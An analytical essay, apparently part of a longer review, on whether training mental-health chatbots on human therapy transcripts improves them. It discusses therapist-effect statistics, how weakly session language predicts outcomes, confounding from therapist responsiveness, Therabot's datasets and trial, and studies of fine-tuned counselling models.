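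Following a manual may keep weak therapists from doing badly, limit good ones, or both. The comparison is confounded by profession, since all the CBT therapists were psychologists, while about two-thirds of the psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or training to be. If the pattern is real, a developer has more reason to be selective about psychodynamic transcripts than about CBT ones. The original trial found the two therapies about equally effective on average.

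Therapists' results differ least in online programmes where clients work through set material with a therapist's support. Feliciano, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression*, studied 8,145 clients and 44 therapists and found that therapists explained 1.4% of the variance in clients' change in depression. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults*, found 0.2% to 0.7% in three trials where therapists sent written feedback after each module. The typical gap between two therapists was 0.12 to 0.28 PHQ-9 points, compared with about 1.4 points on Saxon and colleagues' figures.

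These therapists built their feedback from prepared blocks of text, so they had less room to differ than therapists who conduct the whole treatment by message. Results for Talkspace-style message therapy could be anywhere between the two.

### Objections to the estimates

Many studies have too few clients per therapist to distinguish skill from luck. The idea of the exceptional therapist goes back to a 1974 comparison of two therapists who treated a total of 28 disturbed adolescents. Four of the 15 who saw one therapist later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the 13 who saw the other, and the adolescents called the first one "supershrink". The median study in Baldwin and Imel's review had only nine therapists, and Mehta and colleagues had about four clients per therapist.

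Later studies have largely answered this objection. The studies in Johns and colleagues' review had a median of 57.5 therapists, and the average therapist effect was still about 5%. The exact size of the effect in any one setting remains uncertain, especially when the study is small.

Caseloads are also very unequal. In one of Heinrich and colleagues' trials, one therapist had four clients and another had 297. Multilevel models can account for this by giving less weight to averages based on few clients. They are less able to correct for differences between therapists' clients. If one therapist gets the hardest cases, the model can adjust for the severity the clinic measured, but not for unrecorded problems such as a violent partner. Some clinics reduce this problem by assigning each client to whichever therapist has a free slot.

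Bo, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, respond to another objection, that 5% is too little to matter. They say that having therapy rather than waiting for it explains only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, and that the choice between established therapies explains 0% to 1%. The comparison with 20% is a bit loose, because that figure includes untreated people, while the therapist effect is measured only among treated people.

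The recovery rates are a better reply, because a client would care a great deal whether her chance of recovery was one in four or nearly two in three. Therapists are not unusual among health professionals in this respect. *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* gives 3% to 10% as the plausible range for practitioner effects across psychotherapy, surgery and medicine.

### Clients who get worse

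Few adults get clearly worse during therapy, as measured by questionnaires. Researchers usually say a client has deteriorated if her score worsens by more than measurement error could explain. In Saxon and colleagues' data, this happened to 1.1% of clients who completed therapy and 3.4% of those who dropped out. Ehlers and colleagues found a rate of 1.2% for PTSD symptoms. In *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting*, the rates among 1,221 courses of therapy were 0.7% for depression, 1.1% for anxiety and 1.8% for stress.

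These rates may be slightly too low. Many people start therapy when they feel at their worst, so their symptom scores would tend to fall even without treatment, and the studies miss anyone who got worse after their last questionnaire. Children seem to do less well. Bo and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of children deteriorated in community clinics and 14% in a managed-care service.

Removing the adults who got worse would therefore change a training set very little. Far more clients simply didn't recover (54.8% in Saxon and colleagues' data). Even with the eight strongest therapists, more than a third of clients didn't recover, so a dataset drawn only from those therapists would still contain many unsuccessful courses of therapy.

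### Experience and self-assessment

Experience seems to be a poor guide to a therapist's results, although it would be a convenient way to choose therapists because companies already know how long each has practised. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists and 6,591 clients at a US university counselling centre. The data covered nearly five years per therapist on average, and almost eighteen for some. The therapists could see their clients' scores throughout, which should have helped them learn. On average, their results got very slightly worse as they gained experience, although fewer of their clients left after one or two sessions.

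The average hides the therapists who did improve, about 39% of those in the study according to Daryl Chow, a psychologist who studies highly effective therapists. A German team repeated the analysis in 2022 and found largely no association between experience and outcome, according to FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*. Heinrich and colleagues also found that therapists who had already treated more clients did no better.

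A 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan followed 45 trainees who had weekly supervision with recordings of their sessions. Clients' distress fell as the trainees accumulated hours, but Chow points out that the benefit didn't build up from one client to the next. The trainees seem to have got better at helping each client without getting better at therapy in general. Each trainee had only four or five clients, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

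Asking therapists to nominate their own best work probably won't solve the problem. Bo and colleagues cite research showing that therapists are bad at predicting which clients will do poorly, and see more progress than measurements show. For the same reason, a developer who used therapists' ratings where scores were missing, as Pullmann and colleagues did, would probably label some failures as successes.

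### What choosing the best therapists could gain

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model only on the top fifth of its therapists, ranked by how far their clients' PHQ-9 scores fell between the first session and the last. It knows only each therapist's average, which is partly luck. Reliability is the share of the variance in those averages that comes from real differences between therapists:

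reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of clients with scores for each therapist. On Saxon and colleagues' variances, ten clients give a reliability of 2.117 / (2.117 + 3.464) = 0.38, and thirty give 0.65. The expected gain from keeping the top fifth is:

gain = 1.40 × τ × √reliability

The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. τ is 1.455 PHQ-9 points.

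| | 10 clients each | 30 clients each | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1 |
| How much better the chosen therapists appear to be | 3.3 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| How much better they really are | 1.25 points | 1.64 points | 2.04 points |
| Share of them who truly belong in the top fifth | about 50% | about 65% | 100% |

The calculation assumes a large pool of therapists who have equal caseloads and whose true effects follow a bell curve and stay stable over time. It also assumes that the case-mix adjustment is adequate and that the company's clients resemble those in the English study.

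The average client in that study improved by 6.8 points, so clients of the chosen therapists would improve by about 8.1 or 8.4. In Saxon and colleagues' model, the extra 1.3 or 1.6 points is roughly the improvement associated with three or four more sessions. That gain is worthwhile for a client, though a chatbot trained on these therapists' transcripts might not reproduce all of it.

If each therapist had ten clients, the chosen therapists would seem to be 3.3 points better than average, but more than half of that lead would be luck. Ten is realistic, since Pullmann and colleagues' trial had about eleven clients per therapist. A company that judged its chosen therapists by the same scores it had used to choose them would greatly overestimate how much better than average they were.

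Ranking therapists by their average results is also misleading when caseloads differ. Averages based on few clients vary more, so therapists who have seen very few clients fill the top places. Multiplying each therapist's lead over the average by its reliability corrects for this. A therapist who is 4 points above average with ten clients has an estimated true lead of 1.5 points. One who is 2 points above average with a hundred clients has an estimated true lead of 1.7, so she is the better choice.

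Selection also removes about four-fifths of the company's transcripts. If the company can't lose that many, it could drop only the bottom fifth of therapists, but this would bring a quarter of the gain, or 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Keeping the fifth of clients who improved most, regardless of therapist, would produce a dataset whose therapists were only about half a point better than average. This method judges each therapist by a single client, with a reliability of 0.058. The estimate leaves out any benefit from including unusually good work that a therapist may have done with a particular client, because the model counts that as variation between clients. Weighting examples by outcome during training would be affected by luck in the same way.

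Online services may have less to gain from choosing between therapists. In the insurance-based service, therapists explained only 1.5% of the variance for depression. If that figure applied and scores varied as much overall as in the English study, keeping the top fifth of therapists would gain about 0.4 points with ten clients each and 0.6 with thirty. Selection could therefore help least for the written exchanges that most resemble a chatbot conversation.

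Outside researchers could rarely select therapists by their clients' outcomes, because the transcript collections open to them lack outcome scores. A company that has the scores, such as Talkspace, would have to select the therapists before removing the IDs that link them to their transcripts.

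## Do transcripts show which responses help clients?

Training a chatbot on transcripts from good therapists only helps if what makes them good shows up in their words. For decades, researchers have compared what therapists say with how their clients fare, and most of the links they have found are weak. Wording may still matter, because good therapists change what they say to suit the client, which can hide the benefit of a helpful reply or even make it look harmful.

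### Does following the method help?

A developer without outcome scores could keep the transcripts that score highest for fidelity. This makes sense only if clients in high-scoring sessions improve more.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies and found almost no link between therapists' adherence or competence and client outcomes. The correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was significantly different from zero. Squaring the correlation for competence shows that it accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes.

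Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, repeated the analysis with 62 studies. Adherence still had no significant link with outcome. Competence had a correlation with outcome of 0.17, which explains about 3% of the variation, in studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist. In the seven studies that took this into account, the correlation was 0.03. If that drop is real, a high competence score may mostly identify a good therapist, and selecting that therapist's highest-scoring sessions would add little. But the seven studies covered only 517 clients, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.21.

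The link also varied by type of therapy. It was strongest in cognitive therapy and negative in emotion-focused therapy and addiction treatment, so a developer shouldn't use a competence score to filter a collection that mixes therapies.

Fidelity could matter more in ordinary practice than in these studies. Many of them were trials, where therapists are closely trained and monitored and so differ little in fidelity, which makes its effect hard to detect. Outside trials, therapists differ a lot. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a survey of 317 CBT therapists in which 11% often used a treatment protocol and 30% never did. It also cites evidence that therapists drift towards more talking and fewer exercises.

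The study's own results, from two Stockholm clinics, don't support the idea that fidelity matters more in ordinary practice. Experts listened to each client's fifth session and rated adherence at 25.6 out of 48 on average. Therapists nearly always set homework but rarely challenged a client's beliefs. In a role-play with an actor, 76% of the 29 therapists passed the threshold for competence. Competence had no detectable link with how much the 85 clients improved, and adherence had only a few, negligible links. With so few clients, the study could have missed a modest effect.

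It also gives a reason to distrust treatment labels. The records listed a recognised CBT protocol for 95% of clients, but there was no agreement between clients and their own therapists on how closely the treatment had followed CBT. A developer who selects transcripts labelled "CBT" will get transcripts of quite varied therapy.

### Alliance and interpersonal skill

Alliance predicts outcomes better than fidelity does. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, cite a meta-analysis in which alliance accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. For CBT alone, the Stockholm study cites a correlation of 0.20 across 72 studies, or about 4% of the variation. Some of this association may arise because clients who already feel better tend to rate their alliance with the therapist more highly. But Kadur and colleagues also cite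 an analysis that separated the therapist's contribution from the client's. It found that therapists who formed stronger alliances on average got better results, while differences between clients in how strong an alliance they formed didn't predict outcomes.

The therapeutic alliance is hard to judge from a transcript. Chen and colleagues, who used language models to score the Alexander Street sessions, point out that clients and outside observers often disagree about the alliance, and that clients' ratings predict outcomes better. Their text-based rapport score was not associated with how much clients disclosed in the next session.

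In a 2009 study, Timothy Anderson and colleagues showed 25 therapists videos of difficult clients, recorded the therapists' replies, and had raters score them for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and fluency. The therapists had treated 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. Therapists whose replies scored higher also got better results with their clients, while the therapists' own reports of their social skills didn't predict results.

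This is some of the best evidence that skill appears in individual replies. Every therapist answered the same clients, so the differences between replies came from the therapists. But the raters judged recorded speech, and much of the warmth may have come from the therapists' voices. Repeating the test with typed replies would help show how much of the skill a transcript preserves. Even then, the test would identify good therapists without showing which of their sentences had helped.

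### Studies that link words to results

ieso, an English company that provides therapy by typed messages, produced two large studies of session language and symptoms. In *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020) started with 90,934 session transcripts and analysed outcomes for 14,899 clients. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a psychologist sorted therapists' remarks from nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories. The team trained a model to label the remarks in the other sessions, then tested whether clients who got more of each kind were more likely to improve.

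More use of CBT's "change methods", such as teaching coping skills and questioning automatic thoughts, was associated with 1.11 times the odds of reliable improvement. More talk unrelated to therapy was associated with 0.89 times the odds. If half of clients would otherwise improve, these odds correspond to about 53% and 47% improving. Reviewing homework, setting goals in the first session and setting an agenda were also associated with improvement. But a therapist can only review homework that the client has done, so the homework result may partly reflect which clients were already working hard.

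ieso's researchers later studied the clients' side of the conversation. In *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2020), they trained a model on 340 hand-labelled transcripts and applied it to about 34,000 clients. Clients who talked more about changing, or explored their own feelings and behaviour more, had higher odds of improving. Those who argued against change had lower odds. Fine-tuning on the therapist's turns wouldn't teach a model to produce either kind of talk, but a developer could use the client's next message as an early sign of whether a reply had worked.

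Early signs that a response helped can be misleading, though. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* related the content of counselling conversations to three outcomes. Its correlations, when squared, show that content accounted for about 21% of the variation in clients' satisfaction and 18% of the variation in their engagement, but under 2% of the variation in how much their depression scores changed. A developer who selected replies by client satisfaction would therefore learn much more about what people like than about what relieves depression.

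Tim Althoff and colleagues also relied on an immediate outcome in a 2016 study of about 80,000 conversations at a US text-message crisis service. Around a fifth of the texters said afterwards whether they felt better, and the researchers used these answers to compare the 408 counsellors. The more successful counsellors adapted to how the conversation was going, checked their understanding when a message was ambiguous, and used fewer stock replies. This is a problem for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give high probability to common replies, because stock replies are the most common.

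Small studies report much larger effects, but they are unreliable. Kadur and colleagues found ten studies, with 121 clients in total, that coded therapists' remarks from transcripts and measured either symptoms or alliance. In a study of six clients, reassurance, questions and reflections of feeling were more common with clients who did well, with correlations of about 0.8. In the largest study, of 40 clients, the significant correlations ran from 0.09 to 0.17. The ten studies are hard to combine because they used twelve coding schemes, none of which appeared in more than one study. Support and exploration were mostly associated with improvement and controlling remarks with worse results, while interpretations were associated with both.

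Two studies from 2026 used much more text but didn't measure whether particular replies led to recovery. Chen and colleagues examined 119,233 client turns from 1,573 sessions. After a reply that was one standard deviation more empathic than usual, clients disclosed 0.086 standard deviations more about themselves. Clients also disclosed more after questions that invited them to say more. After empathic replies, they expressed more sadness, anxiety and fear, and slightly less enjoyment.

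Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, scored how positive or negative each remark was in 751 online sessions with 94 clients. Clients who reported more distress on a questionnaire tended to use more negative language, with a correlation of −0.31 between distress and the client's score for each session. The therapist's score had almost no correlation with the client's distress (−0.02). Nine of the eleven therapists were students with no previous clinical experience, so the result may not apply to experts.

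Sentiment scores would be a poor way to choose replies. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding replies for making the client's next message more cheerful would penalize empathy. The scores can also misjudge what a client means. In an example from Faust and colleagues, a client reports feeling "less overwhelm" after learning to pause and observe, and the model labels the remark negative.

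### Why a helpful reply can look harmful

Therapists choose their responses deliberately. *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* describes "appropriate responsiveness" as adapting to the client's current state in order to do the right thing at the right time. A therapist who does this well will use some of her most helpful replies with the clients who are struggling most.

Suppose each supportive reply a therapist gives per session adds half a point to the client's eventual improvement on the PHQ-9. She has two groups of clients with the same scores at the start. One group has fairly stable lives. The other has trouble at home that the questionnaire doesn't cover, so she gives those clients more support.

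| | Stable lives | Trouble at home |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement without supportive replies | 8 points | 2 points |
| Supportive replies per session | 2 | 8 |
| Improvement from those replies | 1 point | 4 points |
| Total improvement | 9 points | 6 points |

In her transcripts, clients who got six more supportive replies per session improved by three points less. A researcher would estimate that each reply reduces improvement by half a point, when it actually increases it by half a point. Adjusting for starting scores wouldn't help, because both groups started with the same scores.

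If the therapist gave the second group 14 supportive replies per session, both groups would improve by nine points. The replies would seem to make no difference, even though they caused most of the second group's improvement. A near-zero correlation between fidelity and outcome could arise the same way if therapists give each client about as much of the method as that client can use.

The mistake would carry over into training. If a company kept only the transcripts of the clients who improved most, its model would learn to give two supportive replies per session. Assuming the model's replies worked as well as the therapist's, a client with trouble at home would then improve by three points instead of six.

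Studies show therapists adapting in this way. In one study of 24 clients, which Kadur and colleagues reviewed, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was weak. This is more likely because the therapists noticed a problem and tried to repair it than because support damages the alliance. In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, therapists explained more to clients who asked more questions about the material (a correlation of 0.45), and wrote more empathic statements to clients whose messages contained more content other than questions (0.41).

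The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' result about sadness. Their model included what the therapist had just said but not how the client had felt in the previous turn. If a client is crying, the therapist responds with empathy and the client is still sad a moment later, the data show empathy followed by sadness, whether the empathy helped the client talk about it or changed nothing.

Responsiveness can also make the average amount of a technique the wrong thing to measure. *Treatment adherence* argues that the outcome may be related to how much a therapist's adherence varies over one client's treatment. A therapist who drops the agenda because her client's father died that morning will score lower on adherence, but she is probably right to drop it.

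### What the page leaves out

Transcripts often leave out what the therapist was responding to, which makes it harder for a model to learn when to use a reply. They also leave out tone of voice, which can make "That sounds lonely" kind or dismissive. When Chen and colleagues compared a model's emotion ratings with those of trained students, agreement was lowest for depression, surprise and fear, and highest for disgust and enjoyment. Depression and fear are among the emotions a supportive chatbot most needs to recognise.

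Silence is also missing. Kadur and colleagues cite a comparison in which the therapist spoke much less in psychoanalytic therapy than in behavioural therapy, because so much of the work was listening. Fine-tuning can't reward waiting, because the loss counts only the therapist's words. Software can record how long people pause, and Faust and colleagues kept the start and end time of every turn. But most chatbots answer every message immediately, so they couldn't easily use what they learned about pauses.

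Therapists and clients also refer to things they discussed months ago. "Was Sunday like the last time?" may be an excellent question from a therapist who remembers the last time. A model trained on that session alone would learn to ask about past events it has no record of. Including all of the client's earlier sessions would help, but would also make the client easier to identify.

Transcripts mostly leave out the therapist's reasoning. She may ask about a client's sister because she suspects a pattern, because she is worried about the client's safety, or because she has lost track of the conversation. Researchers can try to reconstruct this kind of thinking. In *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, language models turned transcripts into maps of how each client's problems contributed to one another. The maps seemed coherent, but agreement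 between the people judging them ranged from poor to substantial. The therapist's private notes might give her actual reasons, but in the US they are the records with the strongest legal protection.

Much of therapy's effect happens after the session, when clients may try something different at home. Ewbank and colleagues had symptom scores from before every session but couldn't study long-term improvement. Longer follow-up can matter. In a study of 30 people with depression that Kadur and colleagues reviewed, clients who had spent more of their therapy exploring experiences with their parents were functioning better two years later.

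Message logs have fewer of these gaps, so they are a better choice than transcribed speech for chatbot developers when both are available. They still leave out the therapist's reasons and what the client did next.

Transcripts leave out clients who refuse to be recorded. In the Stockholm study, 38 of the 130 people who heard about the research declined to take part, and 18 of them objected to the recording. Four of those 18 mentioned social anxiety. A collection of recorded sessions may therefore have too few examples of how to talk to people who are afraid of being judged.

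### Harmful and biased replies

A collection of ordinary sessions will include some bad therapy. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* examined therapists' written messages to people with depression. Clients whose therapists more often used an unsupportive tone reported more negative effects from treatment, with a correlation of 0.35. In *Exploring the outcomes of psychotherapy sessions*, a study of clients with personality disorders, the client's problems were explored less deeply in sessions where the therapist felt hostile, helpless or disengaged.

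These correlations have the same weakness as the others, because a difficult client may provoke the hostility. That matters less for training, since a developer can remove a contemptuous reply without proving that it made anyone's depression worse. Software could flag obvious cases, such as insults or a missed mention of suicide, for a clinician to read. It would have more trouble detecting a therapist who is always pleasant but takes over every decision, because each remark may be reasonable by itself.

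Bias is harder to find because it often appears only in comparisons between clients. Suppose a therapist asks her white clients what they want from therapy and tells her black clients what they need. Each transcript might look acceptable, and a developer would notice the pattern only by comparing many clients of known race. De-identification protects clients but can remove the details needed for this comparison. Chen and colleagues couldn't compare groups of clients, partly because the Alexander Street transcripts don't include details such as gender.

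Automated scoring can add its own bias. Faust and colleagues warn that transcription and sentiment models may be less accurate for people who speak a non-standard dialect or use English as an additional language. A developer who filtered transcripts by score could discard good sessions with these clients.

### What would show that a reply helps?

The case for large datasets is that they contain enough similar situations to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of the client's difficulties. Adam Miner, a clinical psychologist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that researchers don't really know which moment-to-moment language accounts for improvement. Studies of a few dozen clients were unlikely to identify it. A company with millions of messages and regular questionnaires could compare clients who wrote nearly the same thing at the same stage of treatment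 but received different replies.

Comparing therapists could work better than comparing clients. If a clinic assigns each new client to whoever has a free slot, its therapists should have similar mixes of clients. Suppose one therapist in the earlier example habitually gives every client two more supportive replies per session than her colleagues do. Her clients would improve by one point more on average, which is the true benefit of those extra replies. However, the comparison needs many therapists, and one who gives more support may also differ in other ways that help clients, such as being more punctual, more experienced or better at remembering names.

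Only an experiment would show which responses help clients. *Experimental Manipulations to Test Theory-Driven Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Southward and Sauer-Zavala, 2020) describes a trial that randomises clients at several decision points during treatment. A text-based therapy service could adapt this design to test replies. Each client would be randomly assigned at the outset to one of two kinds of reply that clinicians consider acceptable, such as asking what got in the way or offering a smaller task. Whenever the client said she hadn't done her homework, software would suggest that kind of reply to her therapist.

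Therapists would have to be free to ignore the suggested reply. The researchers should then compare clients by the randomly assigned reply, even when the therapist wrote something else. If they compared the replies clients received, therapists' judgments about who needed which one would distort the result again.

Such a trial would have to be large. If clients' improvement varied as much as in Saxon and colleagues' English data, a trial would need about 580 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one PHQ-9 point, and about 2,300 in each group to detect half a point. Ewbank and colleagues analysed more than three times as many clients as the larger trial would require, so a big online service could run a trial of that size. Each trial would test only one choice between two replies, so the service would need another trial for every other choice it wanted to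 test.

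## What do models learn from human sessions?

Developers have already trained chatbots on human conversations, without waiting for trials of individual replies. Their results suggest that models easily pick up therapists' habits, including some that make no sense in a chat window. There is much less evidence that these habits help users.

### Therabot's three datasets

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began developing the chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. In a podcast interview, Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Jacobson describes the three kinds of training conversation they tried in turn.

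The first training data came from hundreds of thousands of conversations on online peer-support forums. This was a reasonable place to start, because research had found that people with cancer benefit from hearing from others who have had it. But when the team told the model "I'm feeling depressed" and asked what to do, it replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. People on such forums often answer a description of depression with one of their own, so the model was probably imitating them accurately.

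The team then trained the model on therapists' conversations instead, and it answered the same question with "mm hmm", and then with "go on". Within about five turns it often blamed the user's parents. Jacobson told the podcast Depresh Mode that it did this even when nobody had mentioned them. The clinicians judged about one reply in ten acceptable.

Accounts differ on what this second dataset was. The Daily Beast's *Chatbots Are Taking Over the World of Therapy* calls it "psychotherapy transcripts", which sounds like records of ordinary treatment. Jacobson says it came from thousands of training videos that show psychologists how therapy should go, some with real patients who had agreed to take part and some with actors. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a republished New York Times article, describes transcripts of educational footage, which is consistent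 with both accounts. The failure is therefore little direct evidence about training on ordinary confidential sessions.

For the third dataset, staff and students on the team wrote their own conversations. They chose techniques that would suit a chat from treatment manuals that had done well in randomised trials, then wrote both the patient's messages and the ideal replies. A second team member reviewed each dialogue before it was used for training. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. About six months before ChatGPT came out, the team judged 90% of the model's replies to be what it wanted.

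Jacobson concludes that the problem was the data, not the models. But the rise from one in ten to nine in ten didn't come from a controlled comparison. Language models improved a lot over the years the work took, and members of the team that had written the data judged the replies. His other evidence is his report to Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that Therabot's behaviour stays fairly similar when the team moves to a newer base model, because the training data stay the same.

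### What the Therabot trial tested

The team tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depression symptoms in the Therabot group fell by an average of 51% over eight weeks, and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder.

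These percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list matters more. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that all three Therabot groups improved significantly more than their controls at four and eight weeks. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, and rated their alliance with it about as highly as clients rate theirs with human therapists.

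A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. John Torous, a psychiatrist who wasn't involved, told the New York Times that the design couldn't show whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have helped as much. Jacobson replied that most people with these conditions get no treatment, so comparing the chatbot with nothing is reasonable. His reply is fair if the question is whether to offer Therabot to people on a waiting list, but the comparison doesn't show which part of Therabot worked.

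Other chatbots have had more modest results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, so the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. In eight studies of anxiety, it found practically no effect.

The trial also tested Therabot under close supervision. The New York Times reported that a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it, but Jacobson says he read nearly every message during the first half of the trial, usually within about an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. For example, when some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease, Therabot gave them medical advice instead of sending them to a doctor.

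None of this shows that written dialogues are better training data than transcripts, because every participant with a chatbot had the version trained on written dialogues. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to two chatbots built from the same base model, one trained on written dialogues and the other on transcripts. Accounts of the trial's base model conflict. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch, but Jacobson says the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models that the team had fine-tuned. The team built only the dataset from scratch.

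Therabot was still not available to the public in August 2026. Heinz says the team has never trained on its study conversations, because that would require every participant's consent and removing names wouldn't be enough to hide who they were.

### Why "mm-hmm" works badly in a chat window

When a therapist murmurs "mm-hmm", the client keeps talking and can see from the therapist's face that he is listening. A chatbot user has to finish a message, send it and wait. If "mm-hmm" comes back, it looks like the whole answer, and the user has to type again to get anything more.

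Therapists seem to use fewer minimal responses when they work in writing. Qi (2026) counted these in *When Less Is More*, defining them as murmurs such as "uh-huh" and short reflections such as "that sounds difficult". They made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed motivational interviewing videos, but only 4% to 5% in two collections of typed counselling, the Japanese KokoroChat and the Chinese PsyDial. The collections also differ in language and in the counsellors' training, so the medium may not explain the whole gap.

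These counts suggest how Therabot's second model went wrong. Murmurs alone were 18% of the counsellors' turns in AnnoMI. If half of them were the same "mm-hmm", that reply would account for 9% of the counsellors' turns, while any particular question or reflection would be far rarer because therapists word them differently each time. A model that favours likely replies and has learned little about context would then say "mm-hmm" very often, even though the counsellors said something else in 91% of their turns.

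A stronger model might have avoided the mistake. The team's test message asked what the user should do, and few therapists would answer a direct question with a murmur, even in person. The training data made murmurs a common reply, but the model also gave one where it didn't fit. Jacobson's claim that the model wasn't the problem is hard to assess without training a modern model on the same videos.

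### Teaching a chatbot to say less

Today's chatbots have the opposite fault. Qi, who also led the team that built KokoroChat, collected 284 points in Chinese counselling and 300 in Japanese counselling where the human counsellor gave a minimal response. He asked several models to write the counsellor's turn at each point, and two smaller language models judged whether each reply was minimal.

| Model | Chinese | Japanese |
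|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, told to be brief while the client is still opening up | 97% | 82% |
| Small open model, ordinary prompt | 0% | 3% |
| Small open model, same instruction to be brief | 24% | 35% |
| Small open model fine-tuned on human counselling | 13% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 was one of the strongest commercial models when Qi ran the test in spring 2026. With the ordinary prompt, its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with about five for the counsellors. The judges also rated each reply from 0 to 5 on how likely it was to interrupt the client. GPT-5.4 scored 3.6 in Chinese with the ordinary prompt and 0.1 with the instruction.

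The Japanese result is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning on human sessions changes how a model responds. Qi trained a small Japanese version of Llama 3.1 on 5,592 KokoroChat dialogues, after removing every dialogue that contained a test case. The model's rate of minimal responses rose from 3% to 83%, whereas instructions alone had raised it only to 35%.

Human data didn't always have this effect. A Chinese model fine-tuned on PsyDial gave minimal responses only 13% of the time, though they are about as common in PsyDial as in KokoroChat. The difference between the two models could come from their different starting points, their different training methods, or the type of minimal response in the data, which is mostly short reflections in PsyDial and mostly murmurs in KokoroChat.

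In Japanese, a short instruction worked as well for GPT-5.4 as fine-tuning on thousands of dialogues did for the small model. If this holds for other counselling habits, developers with the strongest models may need transcripts less for training and more for working out which instructions to write.

But Qi's test can't show whether any of these models is brief only when it should be, because the human counsellor was brief in every test case. A program that always answered "mm-hmm" would have scored 100%. In KokoroChat as a whole, fewer than 5% of counsellors' turns were brief responses of this kind. The fine-tuned model might respond properly in the rest, or it might behave like Therabot's second model. Testing it on a random sample of turns would help show which. Qi also warns that repeated murmurs may irritate people, and his study didn't measure whether clients found any of the responses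 helpful.

A developer could also train only on the better sessions. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) points out that KokoroChat's ratings make this possible, but Qi didn't select by score.

### Models tuned on Psych8k and MentalChat16K

In *ChatCounselor*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that they rewrote the Psych8k sessions because the raw transcripts were too fragmented to train on. Many turns were only a murmur, and most conveyed very little. They had GPT-4 combine every ten exchanges into a single message and reply, each more than 50 words long.

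This removes the murmurs, but also much of the therapist's work. In an example from the paper, a therapist asks a woman who has lost a baby one short question at a time. The questions cover her husband, past treatment, earlier depression and family history. In GPT-4's version, the woman volunteers nearly all of this information in a single message, and the counsellor replies with a paragraph about treatment options.

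Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Vicuna on these pairs to make ChatCounselor. It gave one reply to each of 229 questions, and GPT-4 compared its replies with other models' on seven counselling skills, such as reflecting feelings and asking for relevant information. ChatCounselor beat four other small open models. It also beat the original Vicuna at reflection and at asking for more information, though Vicuna came close on giving direct suggestions. The comparison with the original Vicuna is fair, and it suggests that even condensed sessions taught the model to ask for more information.

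ChatCounselor still lost to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-4, which tended to favour long replies full of suggestions even though they had told it to ignore length. They may be right, and some people they surveyed preferred ChatCounselor's more interactive style, but the paper gives no figures for the survey.

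In a later comparison, ChatCounselor scored lower than two general models of the same size. Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, gave a range of models 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum, and had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro score the replies from 1 to 10 on qualities such as empathy and safety. ChatCounselor, which they call ChatPsychiatrist, averaged 6.91, while a newer Vicuna with no counselling training averaged 7.20 and Mistral-Instruct averaged 7.99. Within two years, ordinary progress in small models had outweighed any benefit from training on Psych8k.

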